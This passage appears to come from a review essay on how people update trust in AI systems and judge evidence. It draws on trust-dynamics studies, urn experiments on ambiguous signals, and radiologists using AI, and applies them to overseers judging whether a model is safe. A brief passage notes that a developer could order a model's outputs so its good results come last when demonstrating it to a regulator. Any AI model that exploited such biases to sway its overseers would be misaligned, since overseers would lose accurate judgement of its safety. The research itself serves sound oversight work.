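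Some of these unchanged reports are probably harmless. If someone started at 80% with a prior worth ten observations (S = 10) and is still at 80% after nine results, another success should raise her trust by only one point, and few people would move a slider for that. But some participants never changed a report in all 30 rounds, even though they had reason to. Their beliefs were off by an average of 29.5 points both before and after a task, although the results they saw were as surprising as everyone else's. Participants who changed a report at least once went from 30.5 points off to 21.1. A Bayesian with S = 10 would have halved her error, to about 15 points.

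People were more likely to change their belief when a result surprised them. The odds of a change were about 3.8 times as high after a result that completely contradicted a person's belief as after one that completely matched it. Neither AI literacy nor general trust in automation predicted who would leave their belief unchanged.

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) also gives expectations a central role, in a task where people tried to spot deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes). In its computational model, trust affected how willing participants were to agree with the AI's advice, and that trust depended on how capable they expected the AI to be. The model inferred trust from people's decisions, so this is evidence about reliance more than about stated beliefs. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025), 400 people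 detecting deepfakes adjusted how much they relied on the AI based on the risk they perceived as well as the AI's predictions.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Their trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply both times it failed. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested whether this pattern still holds when failures are common.

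The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later completed 40 trials in which they had to say which of two images they had seen before. In each trial, they answered from memory, saw an automated aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

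| Aid's advice | First answer | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |

Failures lowered trust about three times as much as successes raised it. Psychologists call this a negativity bias, but a Bayesian would show much the same pattern. Someone who expects an aid to be right three times in four learns more from a failure than from a success, because she expected the failure less. If her trust of 75% carries the weight of 17 observations, the Beta-Bernoulli formula lowers it by 4.2 points after a failure and raises it by 1.4 after a success. Both numbers fall within the ranges in the table. Without such an asymmetry, trust in a mostly reliable aid would drift upwards. If the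 aid is right 80% of the time, trust stays level only if each failure lowers it four times as much as each success raises it.

This match doesn't show that the participants were Bayesian. The trust scale wasn't a probability scale, and a Bayesian would give failures more weight relative to successes in the 90% group, where trust ended at 82, than in the 70% group, where it ended at 57. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the adjustments, although with 75 people in three groups they could easily have missed one. People may also be biased against failures beyond the Bayesian asymmetry. In *The Belief Update Gate*, people were somewhat more likely to change their answer after an AI failure than after an equally surprising success. But the size of the drop in trust after a failure is poor evidence for such a bias.

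The table's other differences concern what the person did. After bad advice, trust fell 5.0 points when someone switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and 3.7 points when they kept their own right answer, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out. Part of the gap may arise because people who followed the aid against their own memory probably trusted it more at that moment, so their trust had further to fall. But under the formula, their trust would have to have been about a third higher to explain the whole gap. An overseer with this bias would lower their trust too little after a model made a dangerous mistake that somebody happened to catch in time.

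Good outcomes had no comparable effect. Correct advice earned 1.9 points if the person ended up with the right answer and 1.6 if they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants also gave the aid more credit for a correct answer when their own first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points). Yang and colleagues treat this as another bias, a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance. It could equally be good reasoning, because a participant's own mistake is a sign that the pair of images was hard, and a correct answer to a hard question is better evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. The simple formula ignores difficulty and counts every success the same.

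### Which errors do the most damage?

Treating all failures alike is harder to justify when some could kill people. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security threats or moderators protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. Most saw it make one mistake, a false alarm that was either severe or minor and came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no mistakes. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, from 1 to 5.

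Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. A minor error in the same position left it at 3.35. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." It is reasonable to consider severity if trust means confidence that a model will perform as required, since a severe error falls further short of the requirements. It's harder to justify caring whether the error came on the first image or the last, unless a late error suggested that the AI was getting worse.

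The evidence for a combined effect of severe and late errors is fairly weak. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, severity and timing were each barely significant (p = 0.043 and 0.047), and their interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They report that the effect appeared in the military setting but not on social media. With about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions, though, an effect can reach significance in one setting and miss it in the other by chance. Compared with no error, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 on social media, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of setting.

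Because participants rated their trust only once, the researchers also could not observe it falling. An early error might have reduced trust just as much at the time, with the effect fading over the next 13 correct answers, as some participants' comments suggest. An overseer of a dangerous model would worry at least as much about a threat that the AI missed, but the researchers chose not to test this.

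Freel and colleagues point out that a designer could exploit this by arranging an AI's outputs so that good ones come last. A developer demonstrating a model to a regulator could do the same.

### Does trust carry over from one task to the next?

Chatbots do many jobs through one interface, and an overseer may have to judge a model's biology work after seeing how it did on software. Biswas and colleagues found that participants who ended one task with 10 points more trust in the AI began the next with 3 to 4 points more. The researchers call this a departure from rationality because they assume a rational person would carry no trust over from one task to the next.

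That benchmark, under which people carry nothing over from one task to another, seems wrong for a single system. Suppose an AI is equally likely to get 80% or 40% of answers right on any given task, and that if it gets 80% right on one task, it has a 65% chance of doing so on the next. Someone who knows nothing about the AI should expect it to get 60% right on a new task. She should expect about 66% if she has seen it get nine out of ten right on another task, and about 54% if she has seen it get three out of ten right. Carrying nothing over would be rational only if she thought performance on one task was unrelated to performance on another.

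Participants may even have carried over too little from one task to the next. The figure of 3 to 4 points comes from comparing different people, and someone who trusts technology in general tends to give high answers at the end of one task and the start of the next, whatever the AI did. Each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation was associated with 8.4 points more trust at the start of a task. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points for every 10, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

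That comparison probably errs in the opposite direction. A participant who started her second task with unusually high trust would probably have ended it with high trust too, so her starting point on the third task would look like a fall. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task is a better guide, because the researchers assigned the order at random. Increasing that accuracy from 30% to 90% raised trust at the start of the next task by about 5 points, compared with a difference of 12 points for the Bayesian in the example above. However, the example's numbers are invented, and in the experiment the AI's accuracy was always low on grammar and high on pictures, so the 5 points may partly reflect differences between the tasks.

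People's initial expectations of an AI can also persist after they use it for a single task, though perhaps not strongly. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), people who expected more of an AI before using it rated its accuracy higher afterwards, but the correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in ratings.

Watching one AI system can also change how much people trust others. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Manoli and others in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. People generalised more strongly from one AI to other AIs than from one human to other humans. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the systems have in common. Two models from the same developer may share training data and methods, so a failure in one is some evidence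 about the other.

### Watching results and reading a score

Most overseers read a summary score, such as 60% correct, instead of watching a model answer one question after another. The Beta-Bernoulli formula gives the same level of trust whether a person sees ten results one at a time or all at once, because only the numbers of successes and failures matter.

For real people, it probably does matter whether results arrive one at a time or all at once. Suppose someone at 80%, with an S of 10, sees ten successes in a row. Under the formula, she should end up at 90%, but no single success should move her more than two points. If she dismisses each one as too small to matter, she stays at 80%. With a report of "ten out of ten", she should move the whole 10 points at once. If surprise is what gets people to revise, the report is more likely to change her mind. None of these experiments compared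 the two formats directly.

A score also omits how severe an error was and when it occurred, both of which affected participants' trust. Freel and colleagues' classifier would score 93% whether its one error was trivial or severe, and whether it came first or last. Someone who read only the score couldn't overreact to a late error, but also couldn't see that the error might have killed people.

A score can summarize far more results than anyone would watch one by one. If the person at 80% reads that a model got 600 of 1,000 questions right, the formula moves her to just over 60%, and her prior hardly matters. People may not adjust this much for the number of results. In Schreiner and colleagues' experiment on psychological hypotheses, going from 4 studies to 12 raised the weight on the evidence by only about 0.08. Some restraint is sensible, because an overseer may learn little more about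 how well the model will do the work she needs from a thousand questions of one kind than from fifty.

Finally, Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every round, so they could see whether the AI had succeeded. A reviewer who reads "60%" usually sees neither the questions nor the marking, so she has to decide how many of those 1,000 results to believe before she can use the formula.

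## How do doubts about the test and prior opinions change the weight a result gets?

A reviewer who is unsure how much of a score to believe has to rely on how accurate she thinks the test is and on her existing opinion of the model. Economists study doubts about accuracy in experiments, usually with urns of coloured balls, where participants know only a range for how accurate a source of information is. None of these experiments involved an AI, but the researchers know exactly what information the participants lack.

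The method goes back to thought experiments that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds an unknown mix. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with equal numbers whichever colour they must bet on, even though red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in the other urn. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg's ambiguity was about the thing people bet on, while an overseer also faces ambiguity about the evidence.

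### A source that may be strong or weak

Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, filled an urn with either nine red balls and one black or one red and nine black, with equal chances. Participants picked a colour and could win $20 if a ball of that colour came out. The researchers measured how much participants valued this bet by asking them to compare it with lotteries that had known odds. For example, someone indifferent between the bet and a 45% chance of $20 values the bet at 45%.

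The researchers then described a signal urn, which held the same ten balls plus any they had added. Participants valued their bet again, once supposing that a red ball had been drawn from the signal urn and once supposing a black one. For 60 people, the researchers had added five balls of each colour, so a ball drawn from the signal urn showed the original urn's majority colour 70% of the time. For another 69, they had added either no balls, so the draw matched the majority colour 90% of the time, or 45 of each colour, so it matched 54% of the time. They did not tell this group how likely each case was.

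Because the set-up is symmetric between red and black, a Bayesian's two new values must average out to her original one, whatever she believes about how many balls the researchers added. This avoids much of the "anything goes" problem, in which some belief about the source can justify almost any revision.

| Average of the two new values | Known accuracy | Ambiguous accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About equal to the original value | 50% | 32% |
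| Lower than the original value | 20% | 32% |
| Higher than the original value | 30% | 36% |

Ambiguity about accuracy made people less Bayesian, though half of them failed the test for Bayesian updating even when they knew the accuracy. The evidence for the difference is moderate, with p-values of 0.018 and 0.028 from one-sided tests.

Most people also adjusted their valuations too little when the signal's accuracy was ambiguous. Someone who thinks the two versions of the signal urn are equally likely should value her bet at about 68% after a favourable ball and 32% after an unfavourable one. After a favourable ball, only one of the 69 participants came close to 68%, and three-quarters of the rest were below it. After an unfavourable ball, three came close to 32%, and 64 of the other 66 stayed above it. When the accuracy was known, people who missed the benchmark after an unfavourable ball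 were about equally likely to be above it as below it.

So ambiguity weakened the response to bad news in particular. Low starting values can't explain this. Many participants had valued the bet at less than 50% to begin with, which should have made them too pessimistic after bad news. Epstein and Halevy point out that people who suspect the researchers added the 90 extra balls may reasonably underreact to both good and bad news. But no such suspicion can justify their values after good and bad news having the wrong average.

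Liang (2020), in *Learning from unknown information sources*, also found that people underreact when a source's accuracy may be either high or low. They should respond as if the accuracy were in between, but they responded less strongly than that. But in Liang's experiment, the underreaction was stronger for good news than for bad. The journal version of *Learning from Unknown Information Sources* suggests that people are insensitive to uncertainty about accuracy and also dislike it. The insensitivity weakens every response, and the dislike leads them to treat good news as if it came from a poor source and bad news as if it came from a good one. Cheng interprets the experiment a little differently, as a sign that people rule out implausible accuracies more readily after some messages than after others.

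Liang's result is probably the better guide to how people treat good and bad news, because Epstein and Halevy did not set out to compare the two and their benchmark assumes that everyone starts at 50%. Liang also found the same pattern in how share prices react to analysts' earnings forecasts, treating analysts with no track record as the uncertain sources. New analysts may be worse at forecasting, which would justify a weaker reaction to their forecasts in general, but not obviously to their good news in particular.

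If an overseer discounts an opaque pass more than an opaque failure and also requires 95% trust before she approves a release, she is being cautious twice, once in her belief and again in her decision. Her colleagues would see only her final level of trust and couldn't tell how much caution it already included.

It is also unclear whether doubt or complexity caused these effects. The original bet in Epstein and Halevy's experiment depended on two random draws, first of an urn and then of a ball, with an overall chance of exactly 50%. Half of the people who valued the bet at about 50% were Bayesian about the ambiguous source, compared with 6 of the 37 who valued it differently. People who have trouble with layered chances, or dislike them, may react to an ambiguous test in much the same way. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) also suggests this. According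 to Shishkin and Ortoleva, its participants reacted similarly to ambiguous messages and to messages with layered but known odds. However, Liang found no correlation between how people reacted to sources of uncertain accuracy and how they valued bets with uncertain odds. A general dislike of uncertainty may therefore not predict well which overseers will discount an opaque test.

### A source that may be wrong as often as right

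In Epstein and Halevy's experiment, the ball was always at least slightly informative. *Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) removed that guarantee. Participants stated how much money they would accept in place of a $20 bet on an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then drew a ball and announced either its actual colour or the other one, depending on a chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mix.

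Suppose someone thinks the computer's message is correct somewhere between 20% and 80% of the time. Before the message, the chance that the ball is red is exactly 50%. After a message of "red", that chance could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and the same is true after "black". Theorists call this change from a definite probability to a wide range dilation. A person who keeps every probability in the range and acts on the worst one should value the bet less after either message, and should even pay not to hear it.

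Most participants were averse or neutral to ambiguity. Most of this group did not change their valuations, and they typically placed neither positive nor negative value on the message. People with a stronger aversion to ambiguity were no more likely to react. The minority who liked ambiguity raised their valuations substantially, as the theory predicts for them.

This fits better with Liang's result than it seems to. If you have no idea whether a message is true or reversed, the Bayesian response is to ignore it, so people who didn't change their estimates were right, whereas people in Liang's experiment should have changed theirs more than they did. Both results may arise because ambiguity pushes people towards ignoring a message, whether or not they should. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that some people may strategically choose not to process ambiguous information, which would produce this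 pattern. An overseer who treats an opaque safety test this way loses whatever information it contains.

Some schemes in which a sender gains from deliberate vagueness depend on receivers whose beliefs dilate, meaning that new information widens the range of probabilities they consider plausible. If most people's beliefs don't dilate, a developer who tried to profit from vague safety claims would probably gain less than the theory suggests.

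The urn in these questions had known contents, but a reviewer is unsure about both the model and the test. When Shishkin and Ortoleva also left the mix of colours in the urn unknown, ambiguity-averse people slightly raised their valuations after a message and ambiguity-loving people lowered theirs. Standard theories make no general prediction for this case, because ambiguity about the urn and ambiguity about the message can add up or cancel out, depending on how a person thinks they are related.

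### When two tests disagree

The urn experiments used bets to measure beliefs about a colour. *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty* (Dewitt, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured beliefs about the tests themselves, which is closer to the position of a reviewer deciding whether to trust an evaluation. The researchers told 225 online participants about two early-warning tests for cancer, each with results for the same ten patients. The blood test had been right in six of its seven positive reports, and the scan in only four of its seven negative reports. A new patient, with a 50% chance of developing cancer, then got a positive blood test and a negative scan. Participants said whether their estimate of each test's accuracy for that kind of report had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Half of the design swapped the two records, making the scan the better test, and the researchers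 combined the results.

When a scan contradicts a positive blood test, the expected accuracy of both tests should go down. In the researchers' Bayesian model, a positive blood test is right about 72% of the time on its own, but 61% of the time when the scan contradicts it. The blood test is still more likely to be right than wrong about this patient, but less likely to be right than usual, so its expected accuracy should fall slightly. The scan has only a 39% chance of being right, so its expected accuracy should fall too.

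Only 6 of the 225 participants lowered their trust in both tests. A third raised their trust in the better test and lowered it in the other, which would be correct if they knew the better test was right. Another third changed neither. No more than 6% of participants followed any other pattern.

The two large groups, those who credited the better test and those who changed nothing, were both about 75% sure that it was right this time. On average, the first group thought they needed to be 76% sure before raising their estimate of the test, and the second group 84%. Dewitt and colleagues tentatively conclude that both groups treated the problem as a binary choice between proceeding as if they knew the answer and waiting until they did. Of those who changed nothing, 60% agreed that it is incorrect to change an estimate until the patient's true condition is known. Laziness doesn't explain their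 answers, since participants had to move each slider and put it back to record "no change".

Those who waited, however, made only a small mistake. By the rates in the researchers' model, a positive blood test should become only about two percentage points less reliable, and a negative scan about one. Fourteen of the 73 people who changed nothing said the change would be negligible, and they were roughly right. The researchers recorded only the direction of each change, so we don't know how far the others overshot.

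Crediting the better test does more damage when it happens repeatedly. Suppose the two tests contradict each other on ten more patients, and nobody finds out who has cancer. Someone who credits the blood test every time will believe that it has been right in 16 of 17 positive reports, up from 6 of 7, and that the scan has been right in 4 of 17 negative ones, down from 4 of 7. Her trust in the blood test rises and her trust in the scan falls, although she never learned which test was right. An overseer could make the same mistake when a developer's internal test and an outside evaluator's test keep disagreeing. Dewitt and colleagues suggest that people may correct for this by occasionally crediting the weaker test, but their participants saw only one conflict.

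### Filing a guess as a result

Fryer, Harms and Jackson modelled this sort of mistake in 2019, and Epstein and Halevy cite their model in connection with polarisation. In the model, a person interprets unclear evidence in the light of what she already believes, then stores her interpretation as if it were the evidence and updates on it. Her prior therefore counts twice, once as her starting point and again through the interpretation.

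Suppose two overseers receive the same report on a model. Before reading it, Asha thinks the model is 60% likely to be safe, and Ben thinks it is 40% likely. The report contains two clearly good results, two clearly bad ones, and three unclear episodes, such as a false statement that might be an error or a lie. A safe model is twice as likely as an unsafe one to produce a good result, half as likely to produce a bad one, and equally likely to produce an unclear episode. The good and bad results cancel out, and the unclear episodes aren't evidence either way, so Asha should stay at 60% and Ben at 40%.

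Now suppose they read the clear results first, then count each unclear episode as good or bad according to what they believe. Asha counts three more good results, which raises her odds from 1.5:1 to 12:1, or 92%. Ben counts three more bad ones and ends at 8%. They started 20 points apart and finish 85 points apart after reading the same report, and each can point to a list of results that supports their conclusion.

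Someone who believes that a model is safe should think that a false statement was probably an error, so Asha's initial interpretation is reasonable. She goes wrong when she treats that interpretation as certain and then counts the episode as new evidence for the belief that led her to it.

The order of the results also matters far more than it should under this rule. If Asha had read the two bad results first, her belief would have fallen to 27% by the time she reached the unclear episodes. She would have counted all three as bad, and even after the two good results she would have finished at 16% instead of 92%.

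Two people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence without either having made this mistake, because Bayesians with different views of a test can also end up further apart. But those Bayesians could state their views of the test before the result came in, and the views would predict which way each of them updated. Under the model of Fryer and colleagues, Asha and Ben would describe the test in the same way beforehand and classify the unclear episodes differently afterwards.

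The cancer-test experiment offers some support for the idea that people store guesses as facts. Of the participants who credited the better test, 81% said they had assumed it was right. But they relied on the tests' past records, not on an opinion of the patient, so this isn't direct evidence that people interpret a result to suit what they already think of whatever was tested.

### How high a prior is and how firmly someone holds it

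Two reviewers may both be 90% sure that a model is safe, one after months with its predecessor and the other after an afternoon with the documents. Whether a failed test should lower the second reviewer's confidence more than the first's depends on what they are trying to find out.

When reviewers estimate how often a model gets things right, how firmly they hold their prior opinion matters a great deal, as in the Beta-Bernoulli formula. But if they are judging whether the model is safe or unsafe, and they know how often each kind passes the test, only their 90% prior probability that it is safe matters. A failure on the sharp test lowers that probability to 39% for both reviewers.

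A simpler case shows why. Suppose one person knows that 70% of a company's projects succeed, and another thinks the success rate is either 50% or 90%, with equal chances. Both give a random project a 70% chance of success. A test that is right 80% of the time then comes back positive for that project. The first person raises her estimate to 90%. The second would give the project an 80% chance if the success rate were 50%, and a 97% chance if it were 90%. A positive result is more likely if the success rate is 90%, so she should now give that possibility more weight. Her weighted average is then exactly the same as the first person's estimate, whereas equal weights would have given 89%.

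Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, tested whether people behave this way. They showed 118 participants at a Californian university a grid of 100 black and white squares, where each white square stood for a successful project. Participants in one condition saw the grid for a quarter of a second, while those in the other had up to 30 seconds, enough to count the squares. They then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen project was a success, saw the result of a computer test that was right either 60% or 80% of the time, and estimated again. As with the urns, these estimates measure beliefs about the world, not about the source.

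People updated less than Bayes' rule requires in both conditions, by about 8 percentage points after a glimpse of the grid and about 12 after a long look. In Grether's formula, the weight on the test result fell from 0.35 to 0.24 with the longer look, and the weight on the prior rose from 0.76 to 0.88. If the reviewer used these weights, a failure on the sharp test would lower her estimate from 90% to 68% if she held her prior loosely and to 79% if she held it firmly. Under Bayes' rule, it should fall to 39% in either case.

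When asked at the end, 82% of participants agreed that the more confident they were in their first estimate, the less they should respond to the test. They were also far too sure that their revised estimates were correct, so an overseer's feeling that she has weighed a result properly may be weak evidence that she has.

Everyone in the experiment did the glimpses first and the long looks afterwards, so participants may have revised their estimates less in the second half because they were tired or had settled into a habit. About a third of them never revised an estimate in that half. Across all the answers, people who reported more confidence revised less only when the researchers used viewing time to isolate the part of confidence that it had caused. That method assumes that nothing else changed between the two halves.

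Participants changed their estimates by about the same number of points on average, whatever their prior, whereas a Bayesian would change hers most when starting near 50%. This average includes both results that agreed with the prior and results that contradicted it, so it is consistent with the strong reactions to contradictory results in the experiment on faces.

If firmly held beliefs do change less in response to a test, the order in which an overseer sees clear and opaque evidence could matter. An opaque first test may leave her with a vague belief, as Chan and colleagues note, and vague beliefs seem to change more easily with the next result. A clear first test would make her belief harder to change, even if it led her to the same estimate.

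### Weak results and strong ones

Chan and colleagues' participants also gave more weight to the worse test. After a glimpse of the grid, the weight on the result was 0.63 when the test was right 60% of the time and 0.33 when it was right 80% of the time. For someone starting at 50%, a positive result from the weaker test moved her to 56% when it should have moved her to 60%. A positive result from the stronger test should have moved her to 80%, but it moved her to only 61%, five points higher than the weaker test did.

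Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler had already found a stronger version of this pattern. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, people infer too little from sources that are right more than 60% of the time, and too much from sources that are right less often than that. Chan and colleagues found no overreaction at 60%, where the two errors should roughly cancel. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler attribute the pattern to people knowing only roughly how strong the evidence is.

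An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Both results of the sharp test are much stronger evidence than that, so the reviewer would probably underreact to either. If she thinks there is an even chance that the test is blunt, a pass has a ratio of almost exactly 1.5, and she might give it about the right weight.

The same finding applies to test suites of different sizes. Suppose that each task in a suite favours the correct conclusion about a model 55% of the time, that the tasks are independent, and that an overseer starts at 50%. If a suite of five tasks comes out three to two in the model's favour, the favourable results lead by one. That is as much evidence as a single favourable task, so she should move to 55%. If a suite of 200 tasks comes out 110 to 90, the lead is 20, and she should move to 98%. If she follows the pattern that Augenblick and his co-authors found,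 she will go beyond 55% after the small suite and stop well short of 98% after the large one. If she looks only at the percentages, she may even treat the small suite as the stronger evidence, since three out of five is 60% and 110 out of 200 is 55%.

This is an extrapolation, because the experiments varied the accuracy of a single result, not the number of results. But it fits the experiment on psychological hypotheses, where tripling the number of studies hardly increased the weight people gave them.

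Doubt about a large suite can also justify a smaller update. If an overseer sees a 50% chance that faulty scoring made every result random, a score of 110 to 90 should bring her confidence only to 78%. Another overseer who trusts the suite completely might also stop at 78% because she underreacts. If an engineer then confirmed that the scoring was sound, that would give only the first overseer a reason to move to 98%.

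How people respond to a test that is both weak and opaque, such as a small benchmark with undisclosed scoring, is less clear. The weakness should make them overreact, and the ambiguity should make them underreact. The closest comparison is Shishkin and Ortoleva's computer messages, which participants had no reason to think were true more often than false. Most participants ignored the messages, which suggests that ambiguity has the stronger effect. But a message that may have been deliberately reversed probably arouses more suspicion than a short benchmark from a well-known laboratory, so an overseer might still give the benchmark's score too much weight.

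## Do professionals revise their beliefs differently from lay participants?

Overseers usually have training and experience that most participants in these experiments lacked. Radiologists are a useful comparison because their work involves estimating probabilities from imperfect evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists estimated how likely each patient was to have certain conditions, so the study measured their beliefs about patients, not about the AI.

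The AI had been trained on 224,316 X-rays. It used only the patient's X-ray to estimate the probability of each finding, such as a cloudy patch in the lung. In half of the experimental conditions, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, including the doctor's notes and laboratory results.

This AI was less opaque than the one in the experiment with faces. Before starting, the radiologists read how it had performed against other radiologists, looked at 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

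Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a condition as present if five chest specialists, on average, gave it more than a 50% chance. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's estimates and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but it didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The AI's predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it gave the condition a probability in the middle of the range.

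### How much weight the AI got

To estimate how radiologists combined the AI's assessment with their own, the researchers needed the same radiologist to judge the same patient with and without the AI. Of the 227 radiologists, 68 did so. Thirty-three radiologists in Vietnam read every case four times, at least two weeks apart, and another 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it.

Using Grether's formula without the constant, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists put a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on their own estimate. With these weights, a failure on the sharp test would lower the reviewer's trust only from 90% to 78%, compared with 39% under Bayes' rule. With the weights from the faces experiment, her trust would drop to 59%.

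This comparison doesn't show that professionals neglect an AI more than lay people do. The radiologists saw a probability while the lay participants saw a verdict, and the two research teams estimated the weights by different methods. The radiologists also had more reason to rely on their own judgment, since many of them had information that the AI didn't.

The radiologists also varied a great deal, and about 48% became more accurate on average with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but radiologists with a realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

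### Counting the same shadow twice

Giving good advice too little weight is a fairly harmless mistake. Someone who revises her belief in the right direction but not far enough may stick with a wrong decision, but whenever the advice does change her decision, she switches to the one a Bayesian would make. Underweighting alone therefore can't explain why the AI's middling predictions made radiologists less accurate.

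Agarwal and colleagues' explanation is that the radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, reads that the patient has no cough, and puts the chance at 30%. The AI's estimate is 40%, based only on the same shadow. She already has all the information the AI used, so she should stay at 30%.

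But the AI's estimate of 40% is well above the 10% base rate, so taken alone it is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 6. If she treats it as new evidence and applies the weights of 0.26 and 0.88, she ends at 43%, higher than both her own estimate and the AI's.

The data show this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher estimates on average with its help than without it, while a Bayesian would have given lower ones. The researchers also identified cases in which someone who ignored the overlap would be expected to move in the wrong direction. In those cases, the AI's help increased the radiologists' average error by about 4 percentage points. It reduced the error by 9.5 points in cases where such a person would be expected to move in the right direction without going too far.

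A model that ignored the overlap also fitted the radiologists' answers much better than two models that accounted for it. It is less certain how much the radiologists underweighted the AI than that they did so, because the amount depends on what counts as the AI's evidence. In the model closest to full Bayesian updating, the weight on the AI was 0.53. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and they leave open whether the radiologists were bad at updating or misunderstood how the AI worked.

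An overseer can easily make the same mistake. If an outside evaluator and a developer both report that a model refused dangerous requests, but they used the same public prompts, the second report adds little to the first. Giving every report low weight would limit the error, but it would also make her underreact to a report from an independent test.

### Do radiologists also jump from near-certain beliefs?

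In the experiment with faces, people who were almost certain changed their estimates a lot when the AI contradicted them, and people near 50% changed theirs less. Kovach and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the radiologists' data. When the AI's probability was above 66% or below 33%, they found larger changes from extreme priors that the AI contradicted and smaller changes from intermediate priors. They call this evidence suggestive, and they don't report the other pattern from the faces experiment, in which near-certain beliefs stayed the same when the AI agreed.

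Contradiction is harder to define with precise probabilities. If a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 2% and the AI puts it at 30%, both estimates imply that the condition is probably absent, but the AI's is much higher. Simple averaging would also produce a large move from an extreme prior. Someone who always moves a quarter of the way towards the AI's prediction would move 22 points if they started at 2% and the AI predicted 90%, but only 10 points if they started at 50%. The result therefore counts against a fixed likelihood ratio, but it can't show whether radiologists follow the contraction rule, inertial updating or something else.

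Chance differences between two readings could also produce part of the pattern. Some of the radiologists who said 2% the first time must have missed something or misjudged the slider. On a second reading, perhaps weeks later, they would have given a higher number even without the AI. A plot of average second answers against first answers doesn't correct for this, but Agarwal and colleagues tried to do so when they estimated the weights, by using other radiologists' readings of the same case.

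The same problem affects Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a condition was absent. A confident and correct first answer can only get worse on a second reading, while an answer of 50% has room to improve. Splitting the cases by the AI's confidence gives safer evidence, because it doesn't sort them by the radiologist's first answer, which may have been a slip.

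### Researchers and the latest study

Only one of these experiments gave professionals and lay people the same task. Ernst, Hoekstra and colleagues (2018), in *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?*, tested 298 academics who had published in psychology journals and 365 first-year psychology students. Everyone read about two studies of a new treatment for panic attacks. The smaller study, of 40 people, found a large beneficial effect (p = 0.02), while the larger, of 200 people, found no evidence that the treatment worked (p = 0.34). Half of the participants read the smaller study first and half the larger, and the second study was always described as a replication by another group. Participants rated their belief in the treatment on a nine-point scale after each study.

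Academics and students both gave more weight to the result they saw last, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction that people would cling to the first. Belief in the treatment was lower when the negative study came last, by 1.07 standard deviations among academics (95% credible interval 0.82 to 1.32) and 0.85 among students (0.64 to 1.06). The intervals overlap, so it isn't clear that order affected the academics more, but there is no sign that it affected them less.

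Most of the effect came from the negative study, which lowered academics' belief much more when it followed a positive result than when it came first. The positive study had about the same influence in either position. Ernst and colleagues suggest that psychologists had become especially sensitive to failed replications after many well-known findings in their field could not be reproduced.

The belief-adjustment model offers a simpler explanation, because it predicts that bad news lowers a high belief more than a low one. But it also predicts that good news raises a low belief more than a high one, and the academics showed no sign of that. The students did, once the researchers excluded those who had revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

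The effect is far larger than the very small one Schreiner and colleagues found when people gave a single rating at the end. Ernst and colleagues asked for a rating after each study, and the belief-adjustment model predicts that the latest result will dominate under those conditions. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the timing of the ratings. One academic also objected that researchers normally take longer than 90 seconds to understand a result.

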